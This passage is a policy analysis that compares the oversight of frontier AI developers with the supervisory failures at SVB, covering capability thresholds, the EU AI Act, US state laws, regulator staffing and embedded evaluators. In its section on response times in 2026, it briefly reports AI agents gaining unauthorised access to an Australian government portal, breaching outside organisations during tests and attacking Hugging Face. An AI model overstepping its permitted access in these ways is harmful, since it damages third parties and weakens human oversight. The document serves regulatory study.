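METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with its current set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours when METR evaluated it in March. A legal trigger at eight hours would no longer distinguish between the leading models, and nobody could say with confidence which models had passed a trigger at 40 hours. METR could add longer tasks, but models would keep improving while people wrote the tasks and timed skilled workers doing them.

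Even a perfect measurement would be of limited use. The tasks come mostly from software work, so the score has little to do with whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It also leaves out who can use the model and what safeguards the developer has added. Total assets were a similarly incomplete measure of SVB's risk.

Tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network, are closer to the harm regulators want to prevent, but they are also easier to get wrong. A model will score low if the tester allows it few attempts or gives it poor tools, and a developer that wants to stay below a legal line has an incentive to test lightly. This is a reason to have outsiders run the tests, or at least to set rules on how hard developers must try to bring out a model's abilities.

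Under the EU AI Act, a model can already count as having high-impact capabilities on the basis of benchmarks and other technical tests. But Article 51 sets a numerical threshold only for compute, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Until the Commission adds one for capability, a provider whose model falls below the compute threshold can reasonably argue that it did not know it had to notify the Commission.

### The developer's own risk classification

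A developer usually knows before anyone else that its model has become dangerous. Several large developers have published frameworks that divide models into risk levels and state what safeguards each level requires. All three state laws build on this practice by requiring large developers to define the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, publish their frameworks and comply with them. A company that classifies a model as dangerous and then ignores the safeguards its framework requires is therefore breaking the law.

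These classifications are probably the fastest available signal and the most relevant to harm, because developers define them by what a model could be used to do. They are also the easiest to manipulate, because the developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. It can change the thresholds as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

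SVB's own stress tests revealed its liquidity shortage, but its managers also changed the assumptions in their models when they disliked the results. An AI regulator that relied on developers' classifications would need to look most closely when a developer revised its thresholds or tests, particularly if a model was about to cross a threshold.

Unlike SVB, which had no wish to advertise its uninsured deposits, AI developers often want customers to know how capable their models are. That makes it harder for a developer to report low capability to the regulator while selling the model as the best in its field. This helps little when a model is only for internal use, since the developer isn't marketing it to customers.

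### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, classifies models under its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the Critical level for cybersecurity, one above High, covers models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done at any earlier launch (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

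OpenAI's two classifications came less than seven months apart, while the Federal Reserve took 17 months from its staffing request to complete its new SVB team. However, these are the dates of OpenAI's decisions, so the abilities could have appeared earlier. The High classification was also precautionary, so it is uncertain how quickly the abilities changed.

The table shows what the legal triggers would have registered.

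| Trigger | February model, treated as High | September model, named Critical |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute notification | Due before or during training, if the model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP | Same |
| California's compute and revenue lines | No change if OpenAI had already crossed them | No change |
| California's report at release | By 5 February | By 3 September |
| California's internal-use summary | Up to three months after the previous summary | Up to three months after the previous summary |
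| New York and Illinois disclosure statements | Not yet in force | Not yet in force; a statement already on file would not have changed |
| Illinois audit | Not required before 2028 | Not required before 2028 |

OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so the first two rows assume that its leading models exceed the compute thresholds. If they do, the EU's notification probably came earliest, but it would have looked much the same for both models. The EU has a single category of systemic risk, and a provider reporting that a model has exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP does not have to state how good the model is at hacking.

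California's release report would have contained the classification, but the law allows a developer to publish the report on the day it releases the model. The internal-use summary could arrive before or after the release. For example, if OpenAI had sent a summary in mid-July and kept to a three-month schedule, the next would have been due in mid-October, six weeks after the release. California also lets a developer choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas New York and Illinois require the state's agreement.

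The release date is also an awkward trigger because, under all three state laws, a developer does not "deploy" a model by using it internally or by giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation. The evaluation exclusion avoids discouraging outside tests, but the report at release can come long after the developer's own staff have started using a dangerous model.

In this case the public still had about four weeks' warning, because OpenAI announced its doubts on 7 August. None of the triggers above required it to, and a less forthcoming developer could have waited until the release.

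### Fixed lines and designation by judgement

Simple thresholds have much the same advantages for AI developers as for banks, even though they miss a lot. A developer can tell before training whether a rule will apply, and small firms know they are exempt. The California Legislature told the Department of Technology to consider several factors in its yearly review, including early determination, simplicity and whether parties other than the developer can verify the result. Compute is simple and can be determined early, but it is hard for others to verify.

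A clear threshold also spares officials the kind of argument that slowed SVB's supervisors, because nobody has to persuade a committee that a bank with $100 billion in assets is large.

The argument for letting regulators designate individual models is that a fixed threshold misses some that warrant closer oversight. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold.

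The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training), the data set and the training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*. The annex also lists benchmarks, autonomy and access to tools, and it presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission's guidance adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive (AI Act Service Desk). This is the best provision in any of the four laws for overseeing a model that improves through better tools without more training.

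But designation depends on officials being willing to act on incomplete evidence. They would have to argue that a model is as dangerous as larger ones, against a company that knows far more about the model. SVB's supervisors were in a similar position in autumn 2021 and put off their downgrades to gather more evidence. An alert from the scientific panel would help, but the Commission does not have to follow it, just as the Board's surveillance warnings about SVB in 2022 did not oblige San Francisco's examiners to change their plans. The Act also says the Commission "may" designate a model it has not been told about, and sets no deadline.

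Wrongly designating a model does less harm than wrongly downgrading a bank, which could alarm depositors. A provider with new evidence can ask for a reassessment after six months. Six months of unnecessary evaluations and reports is a burden for a small company, but it does not threaten the company's survival the way a run threatens a bank's.

Compute is therefore a good way to identify the developers a regulator should know about, early enough for it to prepare. Regulators can use revenue to decide which of those developers should pay for audits and detailed reports, provided that a laboratory with dangerous models and few sales still faces some oversight. Designation is useful for exceptions. None of the three shows that a developer already under oversight has become more dangerous, as happened between February and September 2026.

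The most practical trigger for closer oversight would be a duty to notify the regulator whenever a developer concludes that it can no longer rule out a model having reached the next level of its own safety framework. The duty would apply whether or not the developer plans to release the model. Ruling a level out no longer being possible requires less certainty than finding that the model has reached it, so the developer would have less excuse to delay the notice while it kept testing. A similar duty should apply when the developer changes the definition of a level. To limit the burden of false alarms, the notice could lead to a mild response, such as a meeting and an outside test within a few weeks.

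New York may be able to introduce this without a new law. Its legislature authorised the state's AI office to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. If such a rule had applied in August 2026, with the same 72-hour deadline as an incident report, OpenAI would have had to notify the office by 10 August, more than three weeks before Astra's release.

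## Giving an AI regulator the staff and powers to act in time

When a developer reports that it can no longer rule out that a new model has a dangerous ability, the regulator needs people who can test the model, a legal right to see it, and the power to delay its release during testing. The EU has most of these powers but few people to do the testing. The UK's testers get good access, but only because the companies agree to it. In the United States, the federal government has blocked some releases without publishing its criteria, while the states mostly collect documents.

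### Present staff and powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reports that the office can also interview a company's staff and cut off the company's access to the EU market.

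The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when these powers began. Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* put the whole AI Office at about 145 people and said the unit probably needs more than 150. It attributed slow hiring largely to EU pay scales, which cannot match AI companies' salaries. AP reported 38 additional people at the end of July, but these may be largely the same staff, since AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) still counted 36 in September. The AI Founders article also described an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser support the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

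The UK AI Security Institute tests models under agreements with developers and has no power to compel, restrict or fine them. It has still had better access than the EU. In May 2026 it was the only public body in Europe to have tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had by then met Anthropic four or five times about the model without getting access, although OpenAI had offered access to one of its models. Voluntary access can be quick, but the company decides who gets it and when. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discussed one option for the UK, which is to give ministers interim powers before creating a new regulator.

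The US federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on agreements. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* listed formally authorising the centre among the things Congress could still do through legislation in October 2025. If no statute establishes a testing body, the government can take away its mission as easily as it assigned it. CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute, which the government dismantled and repurposed in less than two years, according to *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*.

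Other parts of the federal government do restrict models. ARI, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI legislation, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Dagens PS mentions one case in which US export restrictions stopped Anthropic's Mythos because of concern about its cyber abilities.

California, New York and Illinois require documents and incident reports from AI developers, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A state can therefore punish a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, but not for writing a weak one.

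| Authority | Access to models | Power to demand information | Power to restrict a model | Power to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can request it by law since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, up to removal from the EU market | Up to 3% of global turnover |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | No | No | No |
| US testing centre (CAISI) | By agreement | No | No, though other federal bodies have blocked models | No |
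| California, New York and Illinois | No general right to test | Set reports and statements | No general power | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California |

### The bank's delays on an AI calendar

The Federal Reserve took 14 months after SVB met the legal test for stricter standards to complete a new supervisory team for the bank. In that time, the bank's assets grew by a factor of 1.3. A quantity that doubles every four months would have grown by a factor of about 11, and one that doubles every seven months by a factor of four.

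If a quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a delay of L months. The table applies this to several of the delays at SVB. Four months is close to recent estimates of the doubling time of AI models' time horizons, and seven months is close to the slower average since 2019.

| Delay at SVB | Length | Growth if doubling every 4 months | Growth if doubling every 7 months |
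|---|---|---|---|
| Board approves the new posts | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Draft memorandum waits for signature | Almost 7 months | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Supervisors defer the downgrades | 10 months | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Team incomplete after the legal test | 14 months | 11 times | 4 times |
| Team incomplete after assets pass $100bn | 20 months | 32 times | 7 times |

A regulator that designs its tests on the day it starts hiring needs them to still be useful when the team is complete. If hiring takes 14 months and the length of tasks that the best model can complete doubles every four months, the hardest test tasks would have to be about 11 times as long as those the best model can complete on the first day. Tests with tasks only twice as long would be useful for just four months.

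Task length is a much weaker guide to danger than to capability. A model that can complete a task 11 times as long is not 11 times as likely to cause a disaster. The growth in task length could also slow. A half-staffed team is still of some use, as the small new team supervising SVB showed in its first liquidity examination.

If a regulator had started hiring in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, and had taken 14 months to build its team, it would have finished in April 2027, seven months after OpenAI began releasing its first Critical model. This comparison uses OpenAI's own classifications and does not depend on time horizons.

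### Response times in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to an Australian government portal. The government did not receive a report of this until September. The dates do not show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the access or slow to report it, but either way a regulator could not have acted on it before September.

Another delay became public at the end of July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations' systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traced these tests back to April.

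News of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, came out much faster. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The European Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for these models. It sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, in which the EU's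 technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian portal: access to report | June | September | 2 to 4 months |
| Hugging Face: end of attack to first EU requests | 13 July | 24 August | 6 weeks |
| EU powers to their first use | 2 August | 24 August | 22 days |
| First EU requests to replies still under review | 24 August | 11 October | 7 weeks |
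| First EU requests to news of further questions | 24 August | 24 November | 3 months |

The Commission used its powers within 22 days of getting them. It had known the starting date for years and could prepare, whereas the San Francisco Fed asked for staff only after SVB had crossed the threshold. But a request for information is an early step. According to Mondaq, the requests are legally binding, incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

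The later steps took longer, and on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Most of them were probably answering questions about copyright and training data, which Mondaq describes as a separate set of requests.

The EU AI Office sent safety requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) noted that the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the Commission to follow its requests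 with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

Three months of questions is not obviously too slow for a new law and an unfamiliar kind of incident. According to Bot Mutiny, lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of the duty depends on one uncertain definition. Still, the Commission was using the first and mildest of its powers. SVB's supervisors also reached their first findings quickly, but lost most of their time afterwards.

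### A standing team for each developer

A regulator can avoid the staffing gap by hiring before it needs the staff. Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, urged governments to urgently build their capacity to regulate frontier AI. The San Francisco Fed was late in requesting staff for its SVB supervisory team, which is a reason for AI regulators to hire before a developer reaches a legal threshold.

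The regulator has to know which companies it needs staff to oversee. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover companies rather than individual models. Its illustrative trigger is spending more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. Because the trigger counts planned spending, it can cover a company before the money is spent, unlike the revenue tests in the state laws.

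Proponents of regulating AI companies rather than individual models argue that frontier companies change far less quickly than their models, and that financial regulation also focuses on companies because a failure in a bank's processes can make its products risky overnight. A regulator could therefore assign staff to a company long before any of its models caused concern, and would not have to change the team when the company replaced one model with another.

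Michael Bennett describes what such teams would do in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He notes that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banks. The same numbers give a rough range for AI:

- Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier. With 15 people each, three companies would need 45.
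- Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US companies that produce frontier systems at five to ten. With 20 people each, ten companies would need 200.

The EU's 36 people fall below this range, and the 160 that the think tanks asked for fall within it. But the range is based on bank staffing, and nobody has supervised an AI developer this way for long enough to know how many people it takes. SVB also failed with a full supervisory team in place, which suggests that staffing alone is not enough.

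A speaker at the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) described bank supervisors' planning as an annual, manual process in which most priorities carry over from the year before. An AI regulator that planned this way would set its priorities once for a year in which the time horizon would double about three times.

### Examiners and evaluators inside the company

Some regulators keep permanent staff in the firms they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency places examiners in large banks. Schuett and colleagues suggested that some AI regulators might also work permanently in developers' offices.

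Bennett, however, thinks that continuous access to information and long familiarity with one company matter more than having staff based there, since most of the evidence is digital. He makes an exception for close inspection of a model's internal workings, which he thinks regulators should do on site so that no copy of the model leaves the building.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has gone furthest. Six employees of METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.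 Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can question those publicly.

METR is the only evaluator with the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

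Anthropic compared the arrangement with resident examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison holds for access to information. Evaluators inside a company could spot an important change in an unreleased model months before the public report that California requires at release. They also seem willing to criticise their host. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion.

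METR's arrangement with Anthropic lacks the authority of bank supervision. A bank examiner works for a public body that can downgrade the bank, restrict it or take it to court, while an embedded evaluator can only publish. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, whereas SVB could not dismiss the Federal Reserve. The published terms do not require METR to tell a government what it finds, or a government to respond.

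Evaluators can still fill a gap in AI oversight, because governments know much less about AI developers than they did about SVB. But their findings, like the Federal Reserve's new monthly reports, need to reach an official who is required to respond. A law could give evaluators a protected channel to the regulator and set a deadline for the regulator's reply.

A team of six is also very small, about a third the size of the one the Federal Reserve planned for SVB, a much simpler company to understand. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and called the arrangement a pilot.

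### Decisions with dates and owners

SVB's supervisors had the staff and powers to act for most of 2022, but their decisions stalled. Three rules would counter the same problem at an AI regulator, although they are mostly inferred from banking and not taken from published AI proposals.

A *temporary measure* would delay a model's release, or limit who can use it, for a short fixed period while the regulator tests the model. It would lapse unless the regulator renewed it and gave new reasons. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that supervisors be able to delay deployments, require changes to systems and, in extreme cases, revoke licences. The automatic expiry is an addition to Wills's proposal.

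A hold that expires quickly does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. In the simple model described earlier, an examiner for whom a wrong action is three times as bad as a wrong delay should wait until a problem is 75% likely. If a one-month hold replaced a nine-month one and did a ninth as much harm, a wrong action would be only a third as bad as a wrong delay, and the threshold would fall to 25%. An examiner who initially thought a problem was 20% likely, and whose odds rose by half each month, would then wait about three weeks instead of about six months. In practice the wait would shrink by less, because some of the harm, such as lost customers or an embarrassed official, does not fall in proportion to the length of the hold.

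A *named decision owner* is one official who decides each developer's case and whose name the developer knows. Others can advise, but the official can decide even if they don't respond. Bowman's plan to put one leader in charge of each region's bank supervision is similar.

Requiring regulators to give a written reason for waiting would make delay a deliberate decision. The FDIC's 2023 rule on uncorrected findings already does this for banks. SVB's supervisors discussed their reasons for deferring the downgrades in 2021, but a rule like this would have required them to restate those reasons every month or two. By the spring of 2022, they would have found it harder to write that more evidence was needed.

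The timetable below applies the three rules to GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI later classed as Critical. The periods are illustrative.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level | 7 August 2026 |
| Notice due at the regulator within 72 hours; the named official takes the case | 10 August |
| Two-week outside test ends; the official imposes a 30-day hold or writes down why not | 24 August |
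| OpenAI's actual release to selected customers | 3 September |
| Hold lapses unless the official renews it | 23 September |

OpenAI itself took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to classifying the model as Critical. An outside team would probably not settle the question in two weeks, so the official would have to decide on 24 August with incomplete evidence. OpenAI's limited release to selected customers might well have satisfied the regulator anyway, in which case the official would have given that as the written reason.

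The table separates what others have proposed for AI from what follows only from the bank case.

| Option | Published for AI | Drawn from SVB |
|---|---|---|
| Standing team | Schuett and colleagues; the think tanks' letter; Bennett | Hire before the company crosses the line |
| Examiners or evaluators on site | Schuett and colleagues; the companies' pledges | Reports need a recipient who must respond |
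| Temporary measures | Wills, for delaying deployment | Automatic expiry |
| Named decision owner | None cited here | Four groups had to agree on the memorandum |
| Written reason for waiting | None cited here | Ten months of deferred downgrades |

### Objections to early action

As with banks, most alarms will be false if serious harm is rare, so the first steps should be mild. A needless hold could still cost a developer a lot of revenue, though a hold with a fixed expiry protects the developer better than an open-ended inquiry. Officials who fear criticism could renew every hold, so the power to impose holds would have to come with a limit on renewals or a quick appeal to a court.

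An early trigger can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law whose coverage depends on such properties gives developers an incentive not to investigate them. The warning applies in part to a duty to notify when a developer cannot rule out the next risk level, because a developer that ran fewer tests would have fewer doubts to report. Under their own design, a company covered because of its spending would report regularly on the capabilities it had found and the tests it had run, so a regulator could notice if the testing had stopped.

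They also answer the objection about burden. A high spending threshold spares start-ups and focuses a regulator's limited attention on a few large companies. This argument weakens if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, and they concede that they have no very good answer for the risks from models behind the frontier.

#### Capture and scarce expertise

A regulator that spends years inside one company may come to see things the company's way, a problem known as capture. It is especially serious when the company can offer the regulator's staff much higher salaries. Bennett acknowledges that supervision makes capture worse than other kinds of regulation do, because supervisors have wide discretion and work mostly in secret. Bennett quotes Wills's remedies, which include moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company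 they supervised, and examining the same issue across several companies.

Five years is a long time in AI, but rotating staff more often would destroy the familiarity with one company that the team exists to build. As SVB showed, a new team takes a long time to get to know a firm. Comparing companies on the same issue is a safeguard that avoids this loss. It also needs fewer specialists, since one expert on biological weapons could test every developer's model.

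Embedded evaluators face a stronger version of the problem because the companies they assess choose them. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

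Regulators also need developers' employees to be willing to talk to them. CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, evaluators and regulators will learn less if employees fear losing their jobs for talking to them.

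The shortage of experts is the hardest of these problems to solve with rules. Wills suggests that governments can compete for them by offering the chance to serve the public and real authority to make decisions, though the AI Office's slow hiring shows that this appeal has limits. Levies on developers could pay for higher salaries, just as financial firms often fund their regulators.

#### Discretion and security

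Wills lists arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for companies and mission creep among the risks of supervision. The US government's restrictions, if ARI describes them correctly, show what can go wrong when officials have discretion and publish no criteria. Written reasons for decisions would help developers as well as the public, because they would give companies something to challenge.

Supervisors are also attractive targets for spies and thieves. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model in May 2026, the Commission's spokesperson promised the necessary security precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder. Testing on the company's premises, as Bennett suggests, reduces the danger but makes regulators depend on the company's equipment.

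### Where the comparison with banks stops

A US bank needs a charter to operate, and the authority that granted it can revoke it. AI developers need no licence to train a model. Wills would similarly prohibit training above a compute threshold unless the developer submits to supervision, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) points to the revoking of licences in finance as a model. Without a licence to revoke, a regulator has to find a legal basis for each restriction, which takes longer.

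Bank supervisors also share settled ratings. A 3 for management means much the same at every bank and has legal consequences. Each AI developer defines its own risk levels, so two companies' highest levels may describe different abilities. Bennett points out that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to those used in finance and nuclear power. He thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, since officials cannot write good rules for something they cannot yet measure. SVB is evidence against relying on flexibility alone, because its supervisors had agreed ratings and plenty of discretion but used much of that discretion to wait.

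Banks report their balance sheets every quarter in a standard form, so outsiders can reconstruct SVB's growth in detail. AI developers have no equivalent standard report, though California's summaries of internal-use risks come closest. According to Uuk's newsletter, the signatories of the November open letter wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

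When a bank fails, a receiver can take it over and an insurance fund repays its depositors. AI has no equivalent of either. The first people harmed by a dangerous model may have no connection to its developer, as Hugging Face found in July. Even if a regulator blocks a model's release, the developer can keep using it internally unless the regulator also has power over internal use.

An AI regulator could publish its decisions and its reasons for waiting more easily than a bank supervisor could, because an AI developer has no depositors to alarm. It would need to remove trade secrets and security details first. Investors and customers might react badly to a published hold, but they could not drain the company's cash in two days.

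Acting in time is harder for the AI Office because most of the companies it oversees are American, whereas San Francisco's examiners supervised a bank in their own district. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission fined Google in July 2026 under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". An official who wrongly held back an American model could therefore face a trade dispute as well as an angry company. Hiring more staff would not reduce that risk, but keeping the hold short and publishing the reasons for it might.
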